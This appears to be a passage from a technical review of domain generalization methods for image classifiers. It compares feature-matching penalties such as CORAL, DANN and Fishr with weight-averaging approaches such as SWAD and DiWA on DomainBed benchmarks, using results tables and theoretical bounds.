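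In Fishr, the gradient of the classifier's constant term is the prediction error, $p-y$. ERM's colour rule predicts with 85% confidence, so the error is 0.15 in size when colour is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. The gradient's variance is therefore 0.09 in the domain where colour is right 90% of the time and 0.16 in the domain where it is right 80% of the time. For the shape rule, the variance is 0.19 in both domains. Fishr therefore penalizes the colour rule but not the shape rule, much like V-REx. Ramé and colleagues prove that this part of their penalty compares the domains' mean squared errors.

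With oracle selection, Fishr averaged 68.8% on Colored MNIST, compared with 58.6% for CORAL and 57.8% for ERM. Fishr's advantage disappeared with training-domain validation, as did IRM's.

Ramé and colleagues give a second reason for matching gradient variances. These variances approximate the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly it rises when the parameters change. If the loss is flat in one domain and steep in another, a small parameter change can barely affect the loss in the first but raise it sharply in the second. Matching the variances makes such conflicts less likely, though the approximation holds only under strong assumptions.

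The penalty's effect also depends on which parameters it covers. Matching the average gradients over the whole network gave 57.1% accuracy on Office-Home, compared with 66.5% for ERM. Matching them only in the last layer gave 66.8%, and Fishr, which also uses only the last layer on real images, reached 67.8%. A likely reason is that the early layers have to process the pixels of photos and drawings differently.

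### Results on real images

Ramé and colleagues report these accuracies for the five natural DomainBed datasets with training-domain validation. The margins are standard errors over three repetitions.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | C-DANN | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 82.6 ± 0.9 | 85.5 ± 0.4 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 77.5 ± 0.1 | 77.8 ± 0.1 |
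| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 0.6 | 65.8 ± 1.3 | 67.8 ± 0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 45.8 ± 1.6 | 47.4 ± 1.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 38.3 ± 0.1 | 38.3 ± 0.3 | 41.7 ± 0.0 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

CORAL scores higher than ERM on all five datasets, but only its leads on Office-Home and DomainNet are clearly larger than chance variation. The Office-Home lead is 2.2 points, about five times the standard error of the difference, and the DomainNet lead is 0.6 points, about four times. The leads on PACS and VLCS are just under two standard errors, and the one on Terra Incognita is less than one. These standard errors are rough estimates because they come from only three repetitions. Fishr shows the same pattern, with clear gains on Office-Home and DomainNet.

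The adversarial methods, DANN and C-DANN, do worse than ERM on average, and both trail it by more than two points on DomainNet. The exception is VLCS, where DANN scored 79.7 and C-DANN 79.9 with oracle selection, against 77.6 for ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a similar lead on VLCS in their original runs.

Repeated comparisons are a better test of CORAL than one set of standard errors. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, Chen and Seghouane (2026) retrained ERM, CORAL and about a dozen other methods with three random seeds each. They used the same training settings for every method instead of DomainBed's random search. The next table gives each comparison's difference from ERM in percentage points.

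| Method and source | Selection | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Training-domain validation | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| | Leave-one-domain-out | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| | Oracle | −0.2 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| CORAL, Ramé and colleagues | Training-domain validation | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
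| | Oracle | +0.4 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| CORAL, Chen and Seghouane | Common settings | −1.2 | +1.1 | +0.2 | −7.4 | not tested |
| Fishr, Ramé and colleagues | Training-domain validation | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| | Oracle | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

CORAL beats ERM on Office-Home in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. The first two sets of results come from an earlier and a later version of DomainBed, so they may not be fully independent. Even so, CORAL's average lead with training-domain validation rose from 0.3 points in the earlier version to 1.3 in the later one.

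In the 2026 runs, CORAL scored 82.9 on PACS against 84.1 for ERM, and 75.6 on VLCS against 74.5. The PACS difference is about the size of the spread across seeds, which was 1.1 points for CORAL alone. On Terra Incognita, CORAL scored 41.6 against 49.0, a gap far larger than the spread. With common settings, CORAL's penalty may have been too strong for that dataset, and a search over 20 settings could have picked a weaker one.

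Fishr beats ERM by an average of 0.7 points on these five datasets under both selection rules. Ramé and colleagues present as their main result that Fishr beats ERM on every dataset with oracle selection, but its lead on PACS is within the margin of error. Most of Fishr's overall advantage over CORAL with oracle selection comes from the coloured digits. The averages over the other six DomainBed datasets are 71.1 for Fishr, 71.0 for CORAL and 70.5 for ERM.

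### When the classes have different proportions

Matching features perfectly across domains makes some errors unavoidable when the share of each class differs between domains. Suppose 50% of the pictures from one wildlife camera show deer, while at a second camera the figure is 80%. If a network matches the features from the two cameras perfectly, any classifier that uses these features must label the same share of pictures as deer at both. If that share is 50%, at least 30% of the labels at the second camera are wrong, and if it is 80%, at least 30% are wrong at the first. Any share in between causes errors at both cameras, and the two error rates still add up to at least 30 percentage points.

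Without this constraint, a classifier could be right every time at both cameras if deer are easy to recognize. The errors come entirely from the matching. In practice, a penalty of finite weight trades off matching the features against classifying the pictures correctly.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version that also covers imperfect matching. Let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the error rates in two domains, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ the distributions of the labels, and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ the distributions of the features. If the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do, then

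$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A,Y_B)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_A,Z_B)\Big)^2$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Better matching shrinks the second distance, which raises the minimum error. The bound is loose. For the two cameras with perfect matching, it guarantees a total error of at least 3.7 points, while the direct argument gives 30.

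Matching features can fail even when the classes have the same proportions in both domains. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the points in one domain lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 if they are above −½. In the other domain, they lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 if they are below 1½. Half the points in each domain belong to each class. Adding 1 to every point in the first domain and subtracting 1 in the second makes the features match perfectly, with both domains spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the labels are now opposite at every position, so any classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to 100%. On the original points, a rule that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain.

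Class-conditional matching avoids both problems among the training domains. It can place all the deer in one region of the feature space and all the other animals in another, whatever their proportions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes this kind of matching for domain adaptation, assuming that the features within each class can be made to look the same in both domains.

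Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, separate the two kinds of difference in an upper limit on the error in a new domain:

$$R_{\mathrm{new}}\ \le\ R_{\mathrm{train}}+\sum_c|\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(c)-\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(c)|\,R_{\mathrm{train},c}+L\sum_c\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(c)\,W_c$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$, $R_{\mathrm{train},c}$ is the loss on that class in training, and $W_c$ measures how far the features of class $c$ differ between the training data and the new domain. The constant $L$ caps how quickly the loss can change with the features. If a deer classifier is wrong 5% of the time on each class, a change from 50% to 80% deer adds at most 3 points to this limit. A change in class proportions is therefore fairly harmless to a model that recognizes every class well, but it becomes harmful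 when a penalty forces the pooled features to match across domains.

The evidence from real images is less clear. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) reports that class proportions differ substantially between cameras in Terra Incognita. That fits CORAL's poor result on the dataset in 2026. In the same runs, C-DANN nearly equalled ERM, with 48.9 against 49.0. But CORAL matched or beat ERM in most of the DomainBed comparisons on Terra Incognita.

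Yeom and colleagues also report results for versions of the datasets in which some classes are rare and class proportions differ strongly between domains. On the Terra Incognita version, CORAL scored 76.4, slightly above ERM's 75.3. DANN scored 68.7 and C-DANN 70.3, so class-conditional matching recovered little of what DANN lost. The baseline scores are much higher than usual for unseen domains (ERM reaches 97.1 on PACS), so they probably come from domains the models had trained on and measure how the methods handle uneven classes rather than how well they generalize.

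### Cues that every domain shares

Matching removes features that differ between domains, and these are not always the spurious ones. Suppose a model can recognize a treated collapsed lung by its chest tube, and tubes are equally common in the X-rays from every training hospital. A feature that detects the tube then has the same distribution at each hospital, so CORAL and DANN don't penalize it. C-DANN doesn't either if tubes are equally common within each class, and Fishr's penalty doesn't discourage using the tube if it is an equally reliable predictor at every hospital.

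A real sign of disease may vary more between hospitals than the tube does. If the sign looks brighter on one hospital's scanner than on another's, CORAL and DANN penalize the network for using it until the network learns to correct for brightness. A strong penalty could therefore make the model rely more on the tube than it would under ERM.

Matching can help only if the useful features are distributed similarly across domains and the misleading ones are not. Office-Home may come close to meeting this condition, since its domains show the same 65 kinds of object in different styles. That would explain CORAL's gains there, but these comparisons don't test the explanation.

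### Does invariance carry over to new domains?

Galstyan and colleagues measured invariance directly by training a linear classifier to identify the domain from a model's features. If the classifier does no better than chance, the features are invariant in this sense. They applied the test to the training domains alone and then to the training and unseen domains together.

They also divided the error on unseen domains into four parts:

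1. The error that the model makes on its training domains.
2. The additional error that remains on unseen domains even with the best linear classifier for their features, fitted using their labels.
3. The further error that arises when one classifier has to serve both the training and unseen domains.
4. The rest, which arises because training didn't find that shared classifier.

For example, if these error rates are 2%, 8%, 12% and 30%, the four parts are 2, 6, 4 and 18 percentage points. A large second part means the features are poor, while a large fourth part means they are good enough but the classifier is wrong.

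In their first dataset, a version of the coloured digits, each digit has a different random colour in every domain. Nearly all the methods, including ERM, CORAL and DANN, learned features invariant across the training domains. But the unseen domains remained easy to distinguish, and the error there was usually above 80%. The features still separated the digits within each domain, so most of the error came from the third and fourth parts.

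One method's invariance did carry over to unseen domains. The method penalizes statistical dependence between the features and the domain. At the right penalty strength, its error on unseen domains fell to 9%, equal to its training error. A stronger penalty made the features collapse and raised the training error.

The second dataset, Camelyon17, contains 450,000 images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Its designers kept the class proportions equal across hospitals, so the deer-camera problem doesn't arise. Invariance across the training hospitals extended to an unseen one, but more invariant models were no more accurate. The largest source of error was features that didn't separate tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospital. As the features became more invariant during training, this error grew and fluctuated more, even with plain ERM.

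Galstyan and colleagues then froze the features of a network pretrained on other images and trained only the last layer. These features made the hospitals easy to tell apart, yet ERM's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. IRM did no better on the frozen features, at 8.1%. A model can therefore generalize well without invariant features, but the comparison doesn't show that invariance caused the earlier errors, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and far more varied pretraining data.

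They also prove that a model makes no errors on the test domains if it makes none on the training domains and the features of each class have the same distribution in both. CORAL, DANN and C-DANN can encourage such a match only among the training domains. Whether the match extends to a new domain depends on how that domain differs from them, which the training data can't show.

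## Why does averaging model weights help on unfamiliar image styles?

Weight averaging has improved accuracy on the natural DomainBed datasets more than the feature-matching penalties have, although it doesn't compare domains. When all models started from the same weights, averaging the weights of 60 trained networks gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for a single network trained with ERM. The gains are largest when the domains are different image styles, and they disappear when the shift reverses a false cue's correlation with the label.

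Averaging two networks means taking the mean of each pair of corresponding parameters, about 25 million pairs for ResNet-50, the network most of these studies use. The result is one network of the same size, so it makes predictions as fast as either original. It is surprising that this works, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, and the average of two good networks can be useless.

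### Three ways to average

The simplest method averages the successive states of one training run. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, train a network with ordinary ERM and keep a running mean of its parameters on the side. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after step $t$, and averaging begins at step $t_0$, the averaged network is

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{t'=t_0}^{t}\theta_{t'}$$

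Averaging the weights does not affect training. Arpit and colleagues start the average soon after training begins and use the averaged network for both validation and testing. The method needs almost no tuning, because the interval between averaged steps hardly matters unless it is very long.

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, had already chosen the stretch of training to average more carefully. They adapted an older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which usually averages fewer than ten checkpoints from late in training. They thought this was too few, and they noticed that networks overfit small datasets such as PACS within a few passes through the data, which makes late checkpoints worse. SWAD works as follows:

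1. Train with ERM and regularly measure the loss on validation images from the training domains.
2. Start averaging at the first measurement that the next two fail to improve on.
3. Stop once six measurements in a row are at least 30% above the loss at the starting point (20% on VLCS).
4. Average the parameters from every training step in between.

On PACS and VLCS, averaging the weights only every hundredth step lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and continuing to average until the end of training lowered it by 0.6 points.

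DiWA (diverse weight averaging) averages the weights of models from separate training runs. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues fine-tune 20 copies of one pretrained network with different hyperparameters, batch orders and random image augmentations. From each run they keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. They then either average all 20 or add them one at a time, from best to worst, keeping only those that don't lower the average's validation accuracy.

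A DomainBed search already trains 20 models and keeps only one, so DiWA can average these models without extra training. The largest version averages 60 models from three such searches, each with a different random split of the images into training and validation sets.

### The gain under equal conditions

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on the five natural datasets, against 63.3% for ERM, and beat ERM on every dataset. However, they trained three times as long on DomainNet, which by itself raised ERM's accuracy there from 40.9% to 44.0%. When they reran ERM themselves, it averaged 64.2%, so SWAD's lead under similar conditions is 2.7 points rather than 3.6.

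Ramé and colleagues provide a closer comparison. In the table below, every method starts from the same pretrained network and a classifier trained with the rest of the network frozen, a step they call linear probing. All the methods use training-domain validation.

| Dataset | ERM | Moving average | Prediction ensemble, 20 models | DiWA, 20 runs | DiWA, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
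| VLCS | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Office-Home | 69.4 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 50.4 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Average | 65.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

DiWA scored 68.0, which is 4.7 points above the older ERM score of 63.3, but about half of that gap comes from a better ERM baseline. A moving average of the weights from a single run provides 1.5 of the remaining 2.4 points. DiWA with only five runs scored 67.1, the same as the moving average.

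The 60-run version also uses more of the training images than ERM does. Each of its three random splits sets aside a different fifth of the images for validation, so about 99% of them help to train at least some of the 60 networks, compared with 80% for a single ERM network. With 20 runs on one split, the gain is 2.0 points.

A prediction ensemble runs each image through all 20 networks and averages their outputs. It scored 67.2, close to the 67.6 for averaging the weights of 20 networks. When the classifier started from random values instead, the ensemble scored slightly higher, with 67.1 against 66.8. The main practical advantage of averaging weights is therefore that each prediction requires running only one network instead of 20.

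Weight averaging can also be combined with prediction averaging. Arpit and colleagues averaged the predictions of six networks, each with weights that were a moving average, and reached 68.0% accuracy without linear probing. An ensemble of six ordinary networks scored 66.8%, and a single ERM network scored 64.0%.

DiWA's gains are larger when the domains differ in image style. With 60 runs, it gains 3.1 points on PACS and 3.4 on both Office-Home and DomainNet, where the domains include drawings, paintings or clip art as well as photos. It gains only 0.5 points on VLCS and 1.5 on Terra Incognita, which contain only photos. On the sketches in PACS, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 83.8%. At the four wildlife cameras of Terra Incognita, DiWA did better than ERM at two and worse at the other two.

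### The case for flat minima

Cha and colleagues attribute the gains to the shape of the loss around the trained network. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. A new domain changes the loss for every setting of the parameters. If the change is modest, a network well inside a wide, flat region may still have a low loss, while one at the edge could end up with a high loss.

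They support this with a bound on the loss in a new domain $T$. The loss lies between 0 and 1, there are $I$ training domains $D_i$, and $\hat R$ is the average training loss:

$$R_T(\theta)\ <\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta)\ +\ \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)\ +\ \text{sampling error}$$

The first term is the highest training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the network's parameters, and this loss is low at a flat minimum. $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how much the distribution of images differs between the new domain and a training domain. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap.

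This bound is too loose to explain the results on image styles. Photos and pencil sketches hardly overlap in pixel space, so $\mathrm{Div}$ is close to 2 and the second term is close to 1, which is the maximum possible loss. The bound then holds for any network, flat or sharp. Cha and colleagues also assume that the correct label for an image is the same in every domain, which excludes correlation shift. They acknowledge that the sampling error grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches zero.

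Their measurements are more persuasive. On PACS, they moved each trained network's parameters a fixed distance in 100 random directions and recorded how much the loss rose. The loss rose least for SWAD on both the training domains and the unseen one. Plots of the loss showed ERM's solutions near the edge of a flat region and the averaged network near its centre.

The SWAD paper also compared SWAD with other ways of improving accuracy on familiar domains. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy on familiar domains by 1.0 point but lowered it on unseen ones by 1.5. SWAD raised accuracy by 1.1 points on familiar domains and 1.8 on unseen ones.

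### Objections to the flatness explanation

Ramé and colleagues object that flatness and domain shift are separate terms in the bound. A flatter solution lowers the bound by the same amount whether the new domain is familiar or unfamiliar, so the theory doesn't explain why averaging would be particularly useful under a shift.

Averaging model weights also helps when there is no shift between training and test images. Arpit and colleagues mixed all the domains of each dataset together and tested on held-out images from the same mixture. A moving average of the weights raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on Office-Home, removing 42% and 28% of the errors. On unseen domains, it removed a smaller share of the errors, about 20% on PACS and 12% on Office-Home.

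A stronger objection concerns sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks flat minima directly. At each step, SAM finds a small change to the parameters that raises the loss as much as possible, then updates the network to lower the loss at that point. If flatness were the main reason for the gains, SAM should do about as well as averaging. Cha and colleagues' own results, averaged over the five datasets, show that it doesn't:

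| Training method | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 66.9 |
| SAM | 64.5 | 65.5 |

SAM beat ERM by 1.2 points, which is some evidence that flatness helps, but it was well behind SWAD, and adding SAM to SWAD made SWAD worse. Ramé and colleagues found that SAM also made DiWA worse. On the art images of Office-Home, averaging 20 ERM runs gave 67.3% accuracy, while averaging 20 SAM runs gave 66.7%. SAM with a moving average had the flattest solutions they measured, but it was no more accurate than a moving average of an ERM run.

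Flatness is hard to compare between methods, however, because the ranking depends on the measure. Cha and colleagues, who averaged over random directions, found SWAD flatter than SAM. Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, measured flatness along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply and found SAM flatter than ordinary SWA on two tasks, image classification and summarizing computer code. They also found that SAM's solutions can lie close to a steep rise in the loss. On both tasks, averaging SAM's checkpoints gave the flattest and most accurate networks. They did not test domain generalization, so SAM and averaging may combine better when training and test data match than when they differ.

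The gains from prediction ensembles are even harder to explain by flatness. An ensemble of 20 networks improves accuracy about as much as DiWA does, but it has no single set of parameters that could lie in the middle of a flat region.

### The case for lower variance

Ramé and colleagues start from this similarity between ensembles and averaged weights. When several networks have similar weights, each network's output is roughly the averaged network's output plus a correction proportional to the difference between its weights and the average. These differences sum to zero, so the corrections cancel when the outputs are averaged. The remaining gap between averaging weights and averaging predictions depends only on the squared distances from the average, which are small.

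This allowed them to adapt a standard result about ensembles. Suppose $M$ networks come from training runs of the same kind, and squared error is the measure. The expected error of their averaged weights in the new domain is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

The bias is the gap between the correct answer and the mean prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction differs from that mean, and the covariance measures how much two runs tend to err in the same direction. The final term, called locality, grows with the squared distance between the networks' parameters and their average.

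The example below uses a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.08, and leaves out the locality term. The covariances are invented, but they reflect that checkpoints from one run resemble each other more than checkpoints from separate runs do.

| Model | Covariance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | – | 0.180 |
| Average of 20 checkpoints from one run | 0.05 | 0.152 |
| Average of 20 separate runs | 0.02 | 0.123 |
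| Average of 60 separate runs | 0.02 | 0.121 |

Averaging 20 runs instead of using one removes most of the avoidable error, and averaging 60 removes only a little more. Even with unlimited runs, the error can't fall below 0.12, the sum of the squared bias and the covariance.

Now suppose that all the runs have learned the same false cue, so that the squared bias is 0.80, the variance 0.01 and the covariance 0.005. A single network has an error of 0.81, and an average of 20 has an error of about 0.805. Averaging hardly helps because the networks make the same mistakes.

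Ramé and colleagues link bias to correlation shift and variance to diversity shift. Under correlation shift, well-trained networks all reproduce the training labels for familiar features, so they make the same errors, which count as bias. Under diversity shift, the training data do little to determine the predictions for unfamiliar images, so separate runs disagree more and variance rises.

They derive the second link for very wide networks, whose behaviour during training follows a simple formula. If all training images are equally similar to themselves and not at all similar to each other, the variance at a new image $x$ is

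$$\mathrm{var}(x)=K(x,x)-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{s}K(x,x_s)^2$$

$K$ measures how similar two images look to the network at the start of training, the sum runs over the training images $x_s$, and $\lambda$ is each training image's similarity to itself. The variance is $\lambda-\lambda^2/\lambda=0$ for a training image and $K(x,x)$ for an image unlike any in the training set, because the sum is then zero. This assumes that different training images have no similarity to each other, which isn't true of real photos of dogs, but it shows why networks' predictions differ more on unfamiliar images.

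The same argument only partly applies to unfamiliar images, because they can also increase the bias. If every run misclassifies sketches of guitars in the same way, averaging won't correct the mistake.

### Evidence that disagreement matters

Ramé and colleagues tested the explanation on the art images of Office-Home, after training on the other three styles. They measured disagreement by how often two networks made different mistakes rather than the same ones. The more the networks disagreed, the more their average outperformed the individual networks, and the effect was stronger when more networks were averaged. Separate runs disagreed more than checkpoints from a single run. As more networks were added, up to 60, the average of separate runs increasingly outperformed the average of checkpoints from one run.

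Low disagreement between checkpoints may also explain why SAM and averaging combine badly. Checkpoints from a SAM run differed much less from each other than those from an ERM run. Cha and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for their own result.

Specialized training objectives can create some of the disagreement between the models. On the art images, averaging 20 ERM runs scored 67.3%, while averaging 20 runs from a mix of ERM, Mixup and CORAL scored 68.4%. With 60 runs, the scores were 67.7% and 69.1%. Averaging only Mixup runs or only CORAL runs gave smaller gains, so the mixture itself seems to help.

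Arpit and colleagues found large differences even within one run. As training continued, accuracy on the validation images stayed fairly steady, but accuracy on the unseen domain jumped up and down. A researcher who picks a checkpoint by validation accuracy is then choosing almost at random. They ranked the checkpoints of each run by validation accuracy and by test accuracy and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation:

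| Held-out camera in Terra Incognita | Ordinary network | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Averaging therefore makes training-domain validation more useful for deciding when to stop a run. Choosing between runs remains harder, because validation accuracy still poorly predicted which of several independently trained networks would do best on the unseen domain.

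The variance explanation fits more of the evidence than the flatness explanation. It accounts for the results of prediction ensembles, the benefit of separate runs, and the poor results of combining SAM with averaging. It is also consistent with gains on familiar domains, since separate runs disagree there too. Flatness may still contribute, because SAM on its own beat ERM.

### The coloured-digit test

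Ramé and colleagues tested the prediction about correlation shift on Colored MNIST. The table's column headings again show how often colour agrees with the label in the held-out domain, and the scores use oracle selection.

| Method | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 74.1 | 21.5 | 55.7 |
| Moving average | 68.8 | 72.1 | 10.2 | 50.4 |
| Prediction ensemble, 20 models | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 |
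| DiWA, 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

All three kinds of averaging scored about 10% on the reversed colours, as a rule based only on colour would, while IRM reached 58.5%. With training-domain validation, all five methods scored about 10% on this test.

The gap between ERM and DiWA exaggerates the harm from averaging. Oracle selection can pick whichever of the 20 ERM networks relies least on colour, whereas this version of DiWA averages all 20. The moving average is a fairer comparison because its score also comes from the best of 20 runs, and that score was still only 10.2%.

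Weight averaging probably failed here for the reason the decomposition predicts, that nearly all the digit networks had learned to use colour. Their parameters could also have been too far apart to combine, but the prediction ensemble doesn't combine parameters, and it did just as badly.

### When weights can be averaged

DiWA works only if the weights from its training runs are close enough for their average to be a working network. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Suppose one network's first unit detects stripes and its second detects spots, while another network has them the other way round. In their average, each unit responds weakly to both patterns. Starting every run from the same pretrained network largely avoids this, because each unit already detects the same pattern in every run when fine-tuning begins.

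Ramé and colleagues tested what happens when the runs start or train too differently. All the networks below had the same pretrained layers, and each score is the accuracy of 20 combined models on Office-Home's art images.

| Classifier start | Hyperparameter ranges | DiWA | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared | Wide | 56.6 | 64.3 |

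Starting each network's classifier from different values helped the ensemble, because the networks disagreed more, but it hurt DiWA. A single ERM network trained with mild hyperparameter ranges reached 62.9%, and DiWA with wide ranges scored more than six points lower. Some of that drop comes from worse individual networks, but the ensemble of the same networks fell much less.

The wide ranges are DomainBed's standard ones, and their highest learning rate is about six times the highest in the mild ranges. A researcher who averages every network from a standard DomainBed search may therefore end up with a poor network. Adding networks only when they don't lower validation accuracy gives some protection. On Terra Incognita, with randomly initialized classifiers, this selective averaging scored 50.5%, while averaging all 20 runs scored 48.9%.

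Training each network on a different domain is also risky. In their work on ERM++, Teterwak and colleagues first trained a network on all the training domains, then made a specialist for each domain and averaged the specialists' weights. The result beat ERM by about two points but trailed a moving average of the original run's weights by about two. They suggest that single domains may contain too little data.

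In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer another reason. They compared the changes that fine-tuning makes to each layer and found that the directions of change were much more similar among networks fine-tuned on different DomainNet styles than among networks fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. They argue that this similarity makes the networks harder to combine, because the changes compete and a domain with large changes can outweigh the others. Their method finds a set of directions that all the networks share and removes the parts of each network's changes that mix these directions. It outperformed existing merging methods on average across eight benchmarks.

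Averaging also helps only if the networks have learned useful features. If none of the networks can distinguish two objects in a new style, their average can't either. Pretraining supplies many of these features, and the size of the gain from averaging seems to depend on it.

### Larger pretrained models

Arpit and colleagues repeated their comparison with three pretrained networks. The scores are averages over the five natural datasets.

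| Starting network | Pretraining images | ERM | Moving average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 64.0 | 66.5 | 2.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1 billion | 67.7 | 71.6 | 3.9 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 3.6 billion | 70.6 | 75.6 | 5.0 |

The first two networks are about the same size, so the larger gain for ResNeXt-50 can't come from size alone. ResNeXt-50's gain from the moving average also varied across datasets, from 7.7 points on Office-Home and 5.4 on DomainNet to only 1.9 on Terra Incognita and 0.7 on VLCS.

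Teterwak and colleagues describe an effect that could explain this pattern. A moving average includes parameters from early in training, so it stays closer to the pretrained network than the final checkpoint does. Huge web collections used for pretraining probably contain many drawings and product pictures, possibly including some of the test images. Fine-tuning on a few thousand pictures can erase part of what the network learned from them, and averaging would help by limiting this loss. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from lower variance, and both may contribute.

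Newer results with larger models mostly come from other tasks. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) reports that weight averaging added 1.37 points to a large CLIP-type model that detects fake images, bringing it to 97.04%. Five smaller models trained on separate parts of the data averaged 92.75% individually and scored 94.95% as a prediction ensemble. The choice of pretrained network mattered far more. Older convolutional networks scored 71.70% to 75.79%, while the large CLIP-type models scored 93.36% to 97.04%. According to the paper, its configurations differ in several ways at once, so these differences are only a rough guide. *POINTS-Long* (2026) describes gains of 0.3 to 0.7 points from averaging two versions of a model that handles images and text, on general benchmarks rather than unseen domains.

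On the DomainBed datasets, a better pretrained model can outweigh the benefit of averaging. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) lists SWAD at 68.9%, CLIP without fine-tuning at 70.2%, and CLIP with light fine-tuning at 75.6%. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much CLIP would gain from averaging. SWAD beat CLIP without fine-tuning on Terra Incognita, 45.4% to 33.4%, but trailed it on the other four datasets.

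### Is this a win over standard training?

With the same data and loss, weight averaging beats the usual ERM baseline, which keeps a single checkpoint. A moving average achieves most of the gain with almost no extra computation. None of the three methods needs domain labels for averaging, so the gain is not evidence that those labels help. SWAD even improved a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with no domain labels. The network's accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, rose from 36.7% to 38.8%.

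Researchers classify averaging in different ways. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, list SWAD among the leading domain generalization methods. Teterwak and colleagues treat a moving average as part of the baseline and include it in ERM++. Of all the changes they made to ERM, it had the largest effect. Removing it lowered the average from 68.9% to 65.9%, although accuracy on VLCS rose from 78.0% to 79.8%. (The score they give for PACS without averaging, 72.3%, is probably a misprint, because the stated average requires about 82.4%.)

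More elaborate averaging methods add little when the baseline already uses a moving average. DiWA raised ERM++'s accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. SWAD raised accuracy from 67.7% to 68.0% when added to a version of ERM++ that holds back validation data. Teterwak and colleagues estimate that DiWA with 60 runs takes at least 3.75 times as much computation to train as ERM++.

Including averaging in the baseline also changes how much credit other methods deserve. In Cha and colleagues' comparison, CORAL led ERM by 1.2 points without averaging, but by only 0.4 when both used SWAD. CORAL might have done better with more tuning, since they ran it with its default settings in the SWAD comparison. Even so, a researcher who tests a new penalty against ERM should average the weights for both methods.

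## How much do group labels buy?

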